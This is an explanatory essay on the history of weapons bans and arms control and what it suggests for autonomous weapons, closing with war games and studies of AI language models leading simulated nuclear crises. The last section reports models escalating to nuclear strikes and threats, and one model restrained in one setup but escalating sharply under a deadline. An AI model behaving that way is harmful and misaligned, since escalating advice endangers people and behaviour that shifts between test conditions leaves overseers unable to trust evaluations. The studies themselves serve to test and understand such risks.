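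New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The US government wanted a new agreement that included China.

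On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They announced no arms control talks and set no timetable, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their countries had already endorsed the same sentence in 2022, along with Britain and France, in a statement that also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. Leaders can evidently agree that nobody should use nuclear weapons while refusing to limit how many they own.

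The nuclear arms race had resumed before New START lapsed, and it is too early to say how much the treaty's end will add to it. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that in January 2026 the world had about 130 more usable warheads than a year earlier, and that all nine nuclear-armed states were strengthening their arsenals. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts nine consecutive years of growth. The end of the treaty also ended its declarations, which were a source of official data on American and Russian deployments. Both countries could expand their deployed arsenals quickly by putting more warheads on missiles they already have.

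### Lessons for military AI

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from this history, including that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions. The NPT supports this, but it succeeded in stopping more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas armies that already rely on autonomous weapons would have to give up a capability they already use.

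Maas also argues that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. From 1957, American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, where the Americans argued that missile defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit such defences. The St. Louis tooth survey shows that experts can also make a hidden harm visible to the public. For autonomous weapons, the equivalent evidence would be the targeting logs that armies keep secret.

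The third lesson concerns what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents. When the parts of a complicated system react to each other quickly, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents will happen however careful the operators are. Maas expects many military uses of AI to be prone to such accidents, and therefore considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. People were in control throughout the 1979 false alarm, but they also needed time to check the warning.

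*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes how some analysts find nuclear comparisons useful for thinking about AI, while others consider them a distraction. For autonomous weapons, the comparison is weakest on the number of countries involved, which was one of nuclear arms control's biggest advantages. Two countries built about 97 per cent of all nuclear warheads, so a deal between them covered almost the whole problem, whereas dozens of countries already have armed drones.

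A nuclear bomb also requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can account for them by the kilogram. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no comparable ingredient that suppliers can keep from others. Advanced chips might come close for the largest AI models, but not for drones.

AI Frontiers adds that AI's strategic impact is a matter of degree, whereas a state either has exploded a nuclear weapon or has not. Schelling thought this all-or-nothing quality helped explain why nobody had used one since 1945. Two enemies can recognise a limit of "no nuclear weapons" without discussing it, but a limit of "only a few small ones" gives them no obvious place to stop. Every year without nuclear use has also made the next use a more serious step. Autonomy in weapons has increased gradually, and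 nobody can say for certain when a drone first chose its own target in war.

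## Gas, germ weapons, blinding lasers and landmines compared

Governments have restricted poison gas, germ weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines more than nuclear weapons. Each has its own ban, which most countries have joined. But the amount of harm people had seen before each ban varied widely. Gas had injured about a million soldiers in a single war, and mines had been maiming civilians for decades. Germ weapons had done most of their damage in secret, and lasers had blinded hardly anyone. If restraint comes from visible harm, the bans on gas and mines should have held best.

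### Poison gas

In 1899 a peace conference in The Hague adopted a declaration against projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The ban was preventive, since armies had not yet fought with such shells, and it failed in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French trenches. Germany argued that it had not broken the declaration, because a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain and France soon used gas too, and both sides later fired it in shells, which the declaration clearly covered.

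Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, roughly 1 per cent of military deaths. Artillery killed many times more, but soldiers and the public came to hate gas in a way they did not hate shells. Masks and changes in the wind made gas less useful than its inventors had hoped, and it never broke the deadlock in the trenches. The people who wanted to outlaw it after the war were therefore asking governments to give up a horrifying weapon that had not been decisive.

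The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas and germ weapons. States could keep making and storing both, and many joined on condition that they could retaliate, so the protocol amounted to a promise not to use them first. Italy broke that promise ten years later by spraying mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and villages. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China, which, like Ethiopia, could not retaliate in kind.

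No army made significant use of gas on the European battlefields of the Second World War, though Nazi Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Germany had a secret lead in nerve agents, which are far deadlier than the gases of 1915. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist who helped run the German programme, told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Fear of Allied nerve agents may have helped to deter Germany, although the Allies had none. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked British military planners to consider gas attacks on German cities. They advised against it because gas would slow the Allied advance in France and expose British cities to retaliation. Many officers also disliked gas and had prepared poorly for using it, probably in part because of public revulsion.

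Iraq had less to fear when it used gas against Iran in the 1980s. In March 1988 it also gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people. Photographs of dead children reached newspapers around the world within days. But the US State Department suggested that Iran had used gas there as well, and in May the UN Security Council told both sides to stop using gas but did not blame Iraq.

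The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, forbids states to make or keep chemical weapons and allows inspections of civilian chemical plants. Halabja strengthened the case for it, but diplomats had been working on a treaty for years, and the biggest obstacles disappeared as the Cold War ended. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of those they had. The next year the United States dropped its demand to keep the right to retaliate with gas. Both countries had nuclear weapons and little need for gas. By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

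In August 2013 Syrian forces fired rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin into rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia proposed that Syria disarm instead. Syria joined the convention and within a year had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Few other cases link visible harm so closely to disarmament, but Syria acted only under threat of force and did not disarm completely. Its forces went on dropping chlorine and used sarin again in 2017, and Russia then blocked the renewal of the international investigation that had held Syria responsible.

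Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria all used gas on people who had little or none to use in return. This fits Morrow's finding that violations by one side lead to violations by the other, and it suggests that the ban on use has protected strong states better than weak ones.

### Germ weapons

During the Second World War the Japanese army killed thousands of people in China with plague, cholera and other diseases, in experiments on prisoners and in attacks on towns. Few people elsewhere heard about it at the time, partly because the United States gave the scientists immunity in exchange for their data. When governments discussed a ban on germ weapons around 1970, the public did not remember any germ attack the way it remembered the gas attacks at Ypres.

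Low military value did more than horror to make the ban on germ weapons possible. A disease takes days to disable an enemy, its spread depends on the weather, and it may infect the attacker's own side. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive germ weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and officials worried that germ weapons might give poorer states a cheap way to threaten mass death. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban possession of a whole class of weapons, opened for signature in April 1972.

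The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. The Soviets hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described plans to load smallpox into missiles. Alibek and many colleagues had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

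In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some foreign scientists found this plausible. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and American researchers then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The deaths were sudden, but outsiders could not prove their cause. For 13 years, an accident that could have exposed the largest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention led to accusations but no new limits.

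From 1995 negotiators tried to add inspections to the germ weapons treaty. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying that it would expose commercial secrets and defensive research without catching cheats. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, and it arises here because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much the same equipment.

Nobody has confirmed any large-scale use of germ weapons in war since 1945. The Biological Weapons Convention may have contributed to that, although the weapons' drawbacks would discourage use anyway. The convention did not stop the Soviet Union from building them.

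### Blinding lasers

Armies became interested in lasers in the mid-1960s. A laser beam is silent, travels at the speed of light and needs energy but no ammunition. Armies mostly use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a strong beam can also destroy a tank's optical sensors or the eyes of its crew. According to Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), militaries in roughly thirty countries took an interest in the technology.

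Sweden and Switzerland decided in 1986 to pursue a ban on blinding lasers, and the ICRC took up the cause in 1989. It held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts, and focused on persuading officials rather than publicly shaming governments. Some objected that blinding a soldier is better than killing one. The ICRC answered that sight provides 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory stimulation, and that doctors could not repair the damage.

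Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recounts that the ICRC had no pictures of laser victims, so it used photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. The campaign could use the visible harm of an older weapon because the injury was familiar, even though laser weapons were new.

The experts also warned that the weapons would spread. The ICRC said that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and a report from its 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would have a lead of at most 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch thinks this helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everyone did. In 1995 it had reported that China and the United States were developing lasers to injure eyesight, so at least two major powers had programs to give up.

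States adopted the ban on blinding lasers in October 1995 as a protocol to the CCW. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war. The United States had moved from opposing a ban to leading support for one, but it wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind people permanently. It prevailed in a closed meeting. The protocol forbids states to use such lasers or transfer them to others, but not to make or keep them. It also allows lasers that blind by accident.

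The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held well. No state had used them in war by 2015, according to Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). Rosert and Sauer write that some laser variants had reached the battlefield before the ban, which makes it a little less purely preventive than its supporters say. Still, states agreed to it before the lasers had blinded many people, so governments do not always need to see the harm before they ban a weapon.

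### Landmines

Armies had used landmines for more than a century before the ban, and most governments considered them legal, defensive and useful. A mine usually hurts one person at a time, often in a remote field years after the war has ended, so the rest of the world could easily overlook the harm even though it was widespread.

Campaigners made the harm from landmines visible. In the early 1990s the ICRC and human rights groups collected figures from field hospitals and showed that mines were injuring far more people, in more countries, than anyone had known. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, founded in 1992, grew to more than a thousand organisations, and Princess Diana drew attention to the problem. Photographs showed people who had lost legs. Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". It also disputed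 the military value of mines, citing studies that found they had little effect on the outcome of wars.

Talks under the CCW produced only weak restrictions in 1996, because the countries that relied most on mines could block anything stronger. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Only states that supported a ban could vote in the negotiations, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. Its members may never use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mines from their land.

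According to the campaign's own figures, reported in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty seems to have influenced some non-members. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) writes that the United States made no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, though it gave some to Ukraine in 2024.

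Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led five of Russia's neighbours to leave the mine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending the treaty during the war. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. It does not let a country at war withdraw either. In December 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, also lifted the geographic limits on American forces' use of mines.

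Finland destroyed more than a million mines under the treaty. It now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, wants the mines for deterrence by denial. Officials say they will stay in warehouses in peacetime.

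These five governments left because the threat had grown and they valued mines more, even though the harm was at least as visible as before. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024 (UN News, 2025) and 6,929 in 2025 (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). About 84 per cent of the victims in 2025 were civilians.

The treaty still has 162 members, though, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The five that left were about 3 per cent of its 166 members. But most of those that stayed do not expect an invasion, so they give up much less by staying. The five that left are better evidence of what a member does when it badly wants the weapon.

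Mines are themselves autonomous weapons. The case for them in Finland is that they can stop an invader cheaply and without risking soldiers, which is similar to the case for defensive drones.

### Whether the laser ban is a precedent

Human Rights Watch wrote *Precedent for Preemption* in 2015 to persuade CCW delegates that they could ban autonomous weapons as their predecessors had banned blinding lasers.

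The legal argument starts from the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause still protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The European Parliament used this language against deliberate blinding in 1995. Human Rights Watch believes that letting a machine decide to kill offends the same principles.

Human Rights Watch also draws on the negotiations over blinding lasers. India and Sweden thought these weapons were already illegal, while Argentina pointed out that no treaty dealt with them. All three supported a new rule, so states can agree on a ban without first settling what existing law says. Armies still guide bombs with lasers and surgeons still use them to correct eyesight, although some governments had feared that a ban would hold back useful technology. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly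 allow self-driving cars. Like blinding lasers, autonomous weapons could be cheap enough for terrorists and repressive governments to acquire.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that autonomous weapons are a much broader class than blinding lasers and could revolutionise war, which blinding lasers would not have done. It concludes that these differences make a ban more urgent.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, replied that these differences make a ban much less likely. She combined the criteria described earlier with those of Watts into a list of 12 conditions that favour a ban. Autonomous weapons clearly meet only one, the involvement of campaigners. They are already in use, can act where no human could survive or react fast enough, and need not cause unusual wounds. Violations would be hard to detect, and it is unclear what a ban would cover.

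Blinding lasers fit the same list of conditions much better. States knew exactly what they were giving up and could still dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily, which often achieves the same thing. They could even use lasers to kill people. Crootof calls this distinction between killing and blinding "morally bizarre", but thinks the conditions explain it.

How much a ban weakens an army depends on the next best weapon it may legally use. Suppose that under heavy jamming, 100 drones that find their own targets would destroy 50 vehicles, and 100 remotely piloted drones would destroy 10. Under a ban on autonomy, the army would destroy 40 fewer vehicles for every 100 drones. If engineers developed a radio link that was hard to jam, and the piloted drones destroyed 40, the difference would fall to 10. Dazzlers were already a good substitute for blinding lasers in 1995, when states agreed to ban blinding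 lasers.

The two sides also disagree about whether the weapons exist. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, did not exist yet. Rosert and Sauer count the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radars by itself, as fully autonomous. By that standard, it was already too late for a purely preventive ban.

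Crootof is more convincing about the odds of a ban, but the list is not a reliable guide to every case. Mines were effective and nearly every army had them, yet most states banned them within five years of the campaign's start. Human Rights Watch is right that states can ban a weapon before it does much harm and without stifling related technology. The laser protocol is good evidence for both points, but it is little evidence of whether states will give up a weapon they expect to need.

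Crootof and Human Rights Watch agreed that the next step should be a formal group of experts in the CCW. For the longer term, Crootof suggested a framework treaty to which states could add rules on particular problems, such as accountability and proliferation. Crootof's reasoning was that states may regulate a weapon they would refuse to ban.

### Why a copy of earlier campaigns might fail

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists in Germany, made a more detailed comparison in 2020. Sauer also co-wrote the article on strategic stability discussed earlier. Rosert and Sauer support binding rules on autonomous weapons but argue that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, was pursuing them in the wrong way.

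They divide a campaign's strategy into three parts. The first is the issue, meaning how campaigners describe the weapon and which accepted principles they connect it with. A good description is simple, concrete and emotional. The second is the people campaigners try to move, for example by winning over influential organisations, educating or shaming governments, and building coalitions. The third is the institution, meaning whether to use an existing forum, change its rules or go elsewhere.

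| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Message** | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots", which can sound like science fiction |
| **Typical injury** | Blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| **Main legal argument** | They cause unnecessary suffering | They cannot tell soldiers from civilians | They cannot tell soldiers from civilians, though better software might |
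| **Ease of recognition** | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Hard, because many weapons can operate with or without an operator |
| **Leading states** | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| **Forum** | CCW | CCW, then separate talks | CCW |

Rosert and Sauer attribute the campaign's problems mostly to the issue and the institution, and find few in how it handled people. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and diplomats credited it with putting the subject on the UN's agenda.

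The campaign's main argument was that machines could not distinguish civilians from soldiers. That argument worked against landmines because they will never be able to make this distinction. Targeting software may become able to, and if it became more accurate than human operators, governments could use the same argument to defend autonomous weapons.

The campaign also described autonomous weapons as a category, like mines. Rosert and Sauer think this is a mistake, because autonomy is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon and use for some tasks but not others. Campaigners need a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons to stigmatise the unacceptable ones. But two identical drones may fall on different sides of that line and cause the same wounds. The campaign's allies tried to create a striking image with *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer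 drones, but the film was fiction.

The campaign against autonomous weapons was considering whether to leave the CCW, as the landmine campaign had, but Rosert and Sauer thought this premature. Theories of how norms spread suggest that about a third of all states, including influential ones, must support a new rule before others follow in large numbers. Only 30 states then backed a ban, most of them in the global South, and countries that had led earlier campaigns, such as Canada and Norway, were fairly quiet.

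Their first proposal is to argue that a machine that kills people violates their dignity by treating them as objects, however accurate it is. Better software does not weaken this argument. But the argument no longer draws on visible harm, because photographs cannot show a violation of dignity. A government that expects to be invaded may also think the point too abstract to outweigh its need to defend itself.

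They also suggest a rule requiring human control over weapons instead of banning a type of machine. The rule would apply to any weapon, so states would not need to define a forbidden category, though detecting violations would remain a problem.

Finally, they want the CCW to vote by majority, which its treaty permits, though members traditionally decide everything by consensus. Majority voting would stop one country from blocking an agreement but would not make that country join, so the result could resemble the landmine treaty, which the largest military powers have not joined.

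Rosert and Sauer compared autonomous weapons with two successful efforts to ban weapons and no failed ones, and they acknowledge that their method cannot show which parts of a strategy matter most. The ban on cluster munitions suggests that a campaign can succeed after a slow start. Only 25 states supported a declaration against those weapons in 2006, but a treaty followed two years later with help from several European middle powers.

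### The four bans side by side

| | Harm people had seen before the ban | Military value | Rule | Compliance | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poison gas** | A great deal from 1915; almost none in 1899 | Limited against protected troops | No use (1925); no possession (1993) | Good between enemies who could retaliate; several attacks on those who could not | Fear of reprisal, then the end of the Cold War |
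| **Germ weapons** | Little, because Japan's attacks were poorly known | Low for the US; Soviet leaders disagreed | No possession (1972), without inspections | No confirmed large-scale use since 1945; huge secret Soviet programme | Low value made the ban easy to sign, and secrecy made it easy to break |
| **Blinding lasers** | Hardly any; campaigners used images of gas victims | Low, since dazzlers could often replace them | No use or transfer (1995) | No known use by 2015 | States gave up little |
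| **Landmines** | A great deal, once campaigners had documented it | Low for most states in 1997; higher for Russia's neighbours since 2022 | No use or possession (1997) | Good among most members; five left in 2025 and 2026 | Visible victims while the threat was low; fear of Russia later |

The harm people had seen a weapon cause does not predict how well its ban held. The ban on blinding lasers has one of the best records, although they had caused the least visible harm, while governments have repeatedly used gas, which had caused some of the most. Military value is a better predictor. States kept the bans when the weapon was of little use to them or when an enemy could retaliate.

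Visible harm still mattered in the case of landmines, because without the hospital figures and the photographs, governments would probably have settled for the weak rules of 1996. Visible harm seems to have the most effect on states that can do without a weapon but have had no reason to give it up. Many governments might be in that position on autonomous weapons, but the ones with the largest programmes are not, nor is any country that fears invasion.

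A ban on possession can also be useful after a state abandons it. Finland announced in April 2025 that it would leave the landmine treaty, but it does not expect to start producing mines until 2028 or receive the full order until the 2030s, which gives its neighbours time to see what it is doing and respond. A state that left a ban on autonomous weapons might need only to install new software on drones it already had.

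## What war games and surveys show

Leaders have rarely faced the decisions that autonomous weapons would force on them, such as how to respond when a rival's uncrewed ship opens fire without a human order. Researchers therefore study how people, and lately AI models, respond to invented crises. In a war game, players act as leaders or commanders and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. In a survey experiment, people read slightly different versions of a story and answer the same questions. If researchers assign the versions at random, a large difference in the answers probably comes from the difference between the stories. But participants in games and surveys know that nobody can die, so they may choose differently than they would in a real crisis.

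### Losing a drone instead of a crew

Sacks argued that machines make a weak tripwire because their destruction creates little pressure to go to war. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested a similar claim. Teams of national security practitioners planned a response after an enemy shot down an American military aircraft. The aircraft was randomly assigned to be either crewed or a remotely piloted drone, and the scenarios were otherwise identical.

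Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports results from an early round. All three teams that lost airmen approved strikes on the enemy's forces, and two also sent troops into enemy territory to recover the wreckage and the crew's remains. None of the four teams that lost a drone launched a strike, although all four wanted some response. The sample is tiny, but if three of the seven teams were going to strike regardless of what they had lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost airmen is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiments with military officers supported the result.

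Lin-Greenberg expected this because losing a drone gives leaders less reason to weaken the enemy's forces, and makes them less angry, than losing a crewed aircraft does. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Restraint of this kind keeps crises small, and Lin-Greenberg concludes in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that drones can make crises more stable. But this restraint also weakens deterrence, because a rival can destroy drones without much fear of reprisal. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones may also make conflicts more frequent, though usually less intense.

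The total effect depends on how strong each tendency is. Suppose a state with crewed aircraft gets into 10 confrontations and 20 per cent escalate, giving it two serious clashes. If drones cut the risk to 5 per cent, the state would have to get into more than 40 confrontations before it was worse off. The games measured only what happens after a loss, so they can't be used to estimate how many extra confrontations to expect. The players were also on the side that lost the aircraft, so their calm over losing a drone is weak evidence of how a country would react if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens.

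*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a 2020 RAND war game on autonomy. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. According to the findings, crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but allies may not see the replacement of crewed forces as a weaker commitment to defend them.

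RAND calls the study exploratory. The game shows that the runaway exchange Altmann and Sauer feared can occur with human players, but a single game cannot show whether the same crisis would have escalated with crewed forces. Signalling would be harder in reality, because a rival cannot see which setting a commander has chosen.

### Confidence in a new weapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger series of games, with 580 players in 115 teams. Players took part at the US Naval War College and in countries including Thailand, Norway and Argentina, though 71 per cent of them were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. An equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

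Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, but 9 per cent of teams did in the second, and all of those teams had the cyber weapon.

| Teams using nuclear weapons in the second scenario | Neighbour has no cyber weapon | Neighbour has a cyber weapon |
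|---|---|---|
| **Team has a cyber weapon** | 21% | 11% |
| **Team has none** | 0% | 0% |

In these games vulnerability mostly made people more cautious, and some players doubted that their own missiles would work. Much of the writing on nuclear stability predicts the opposite, that fear will drive a vulnerable state to fire before it loses the ability to. Confidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous than vulnerability. In the second scenario more than 80 per cent of the teams with the weapon used it, often alongside air strikes or raids on the neighbour's nuclear forces, and roughly 30 per cent of the teams without it included it in their plans anyway. The briefings had described the weapon and the vulnerability in nearly identical language, including the same uncertainties, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability.

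A state that believed its drone swarm could disarm a rival might be overconfident in the same way, but this is an inference, because the games included no autonomous weapons. The cyber weapon was also deliberately more powerful than a real one is likely to be, and the teams faced a script instead of a live opponent. At most ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance.

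Some vulnerable teams responded to the threat by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or by automating the launch altogether. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" so that the neighbour would know a first strike was suicidal. Such plans fit Horowitz's argument that states automate when they doubt their ability to retaliate, but Schneider and colleagues report them as examples and don't say how many teams made them.

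### Guessing how far a rival has automated

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research organisation, describes two games from 2023 that varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute over maritime territory with a nuclear-armed rival. Only one of the two groups knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government. The rival's moves followed a script, from pressure on the ally to limited strikes and finally to attacks on early-warning radars and air bases.

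The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war, and in the first round they used a similar mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures. But in the last round, the group that did not know the rival's level of AI chose a significantly stronger conventional response, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". The group that knew more chose limited strikes and tried to leave the rival a way out.

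CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The games don't justify that conclusion, because no group faced a rival without AI. Each group also had only about 15 people, so a statistical test would miss a real difference between, say, 30 and 60 per cent more often than not. The result about uncertainty is more useful, because it suggests that a state which hides its targeting software may lead a rival to attack with more force.

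### Language models as leaders

Armed forces are starting to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to analyse information and suggest options, so researchers have begun to test how the models behave in a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and some built up arms against each other. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

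Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games across seven scenarios, which included a race for rare minerals, a test of an alliance, fear of a first strike and a threat to overthrow the government. In each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

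Payne reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached three levels.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
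| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's 95 per cent figure includes every action at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher actions are threats to attack cities, so a model could be counted without firing anything. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Both of its all-out wars resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by randomly turning some nuclear actions into more extreme ones.

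Counting games instead of decisions also raises the figure. The average game contained about 31 decisions. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each one, independently, 47 per cent of games would still include nuclear use. The scoring rules explain part of the remainder. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Both sides lost troops and weapons in the fighting, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. In the first-strike scenario, the instructions said that failure to act first meant certain destruction.

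The games are more informative about what changed the models' behaviour. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models. When a deadline meant it would otherwise lose, it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent of the time. A model that seems safe in one test may therefore behave very differently in another. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. There were too few games for Payne to claim statistical confidence in every finding, and newer models have since replaced all three.

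War on the Rocks observed that Payne's paper was more careful than most of the headlines about it. One headline said the models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, but no humans played Payne's game. The nearest human comparison is the games by Schneider and colleagues, in which 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons. Teams in those games made one plan per scenario and gained no points for escalating.

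### Would anyone let a model decide?

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the defence writer P. W. Singer objects to this whole line of research. He argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. Autocrats are even less likely than elected leaders to share power. Armed forces want AI for finding and hitting moving targets, but nuclear weapons mostly have large, fixed targets chosen in advance. Researchers found no requests for AI in nuclear decisions among more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects. Singer worries more about arms races, misjudgement of a rival's abilities, and weapons that leave leaders only minutes to decide.

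Payne also says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so Payne and Singer disagree less than it seems. They differ mainly on whether a model's advice would matter. Singer is probably right that a president would not obey a chatbot, but a model could influence the decision earlier, when staff ask it to list the options or estimate what the enemy will do. The games by Schneider and colleagues also pose a problem for Singer's argument, because some teams automated their launch systems. The players were only acting as cabinets and risked nothing, but they gave up control to protect their ability to retaliate, not because they trusted a machine's judgement.

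A newer and much larger test found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Varying the leading country and some of the wording produced 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

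The models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and in 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may reflect real policy differences between the two countries, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

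Jensen and colleagues also asked about arms control, and two of the models declined to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. This was partly due to the question format. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions attached. Governments do the same when they demand inspections before signing an agreement. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, and a single multiple-choice question leaves out how each side responds to the other in a crisis.

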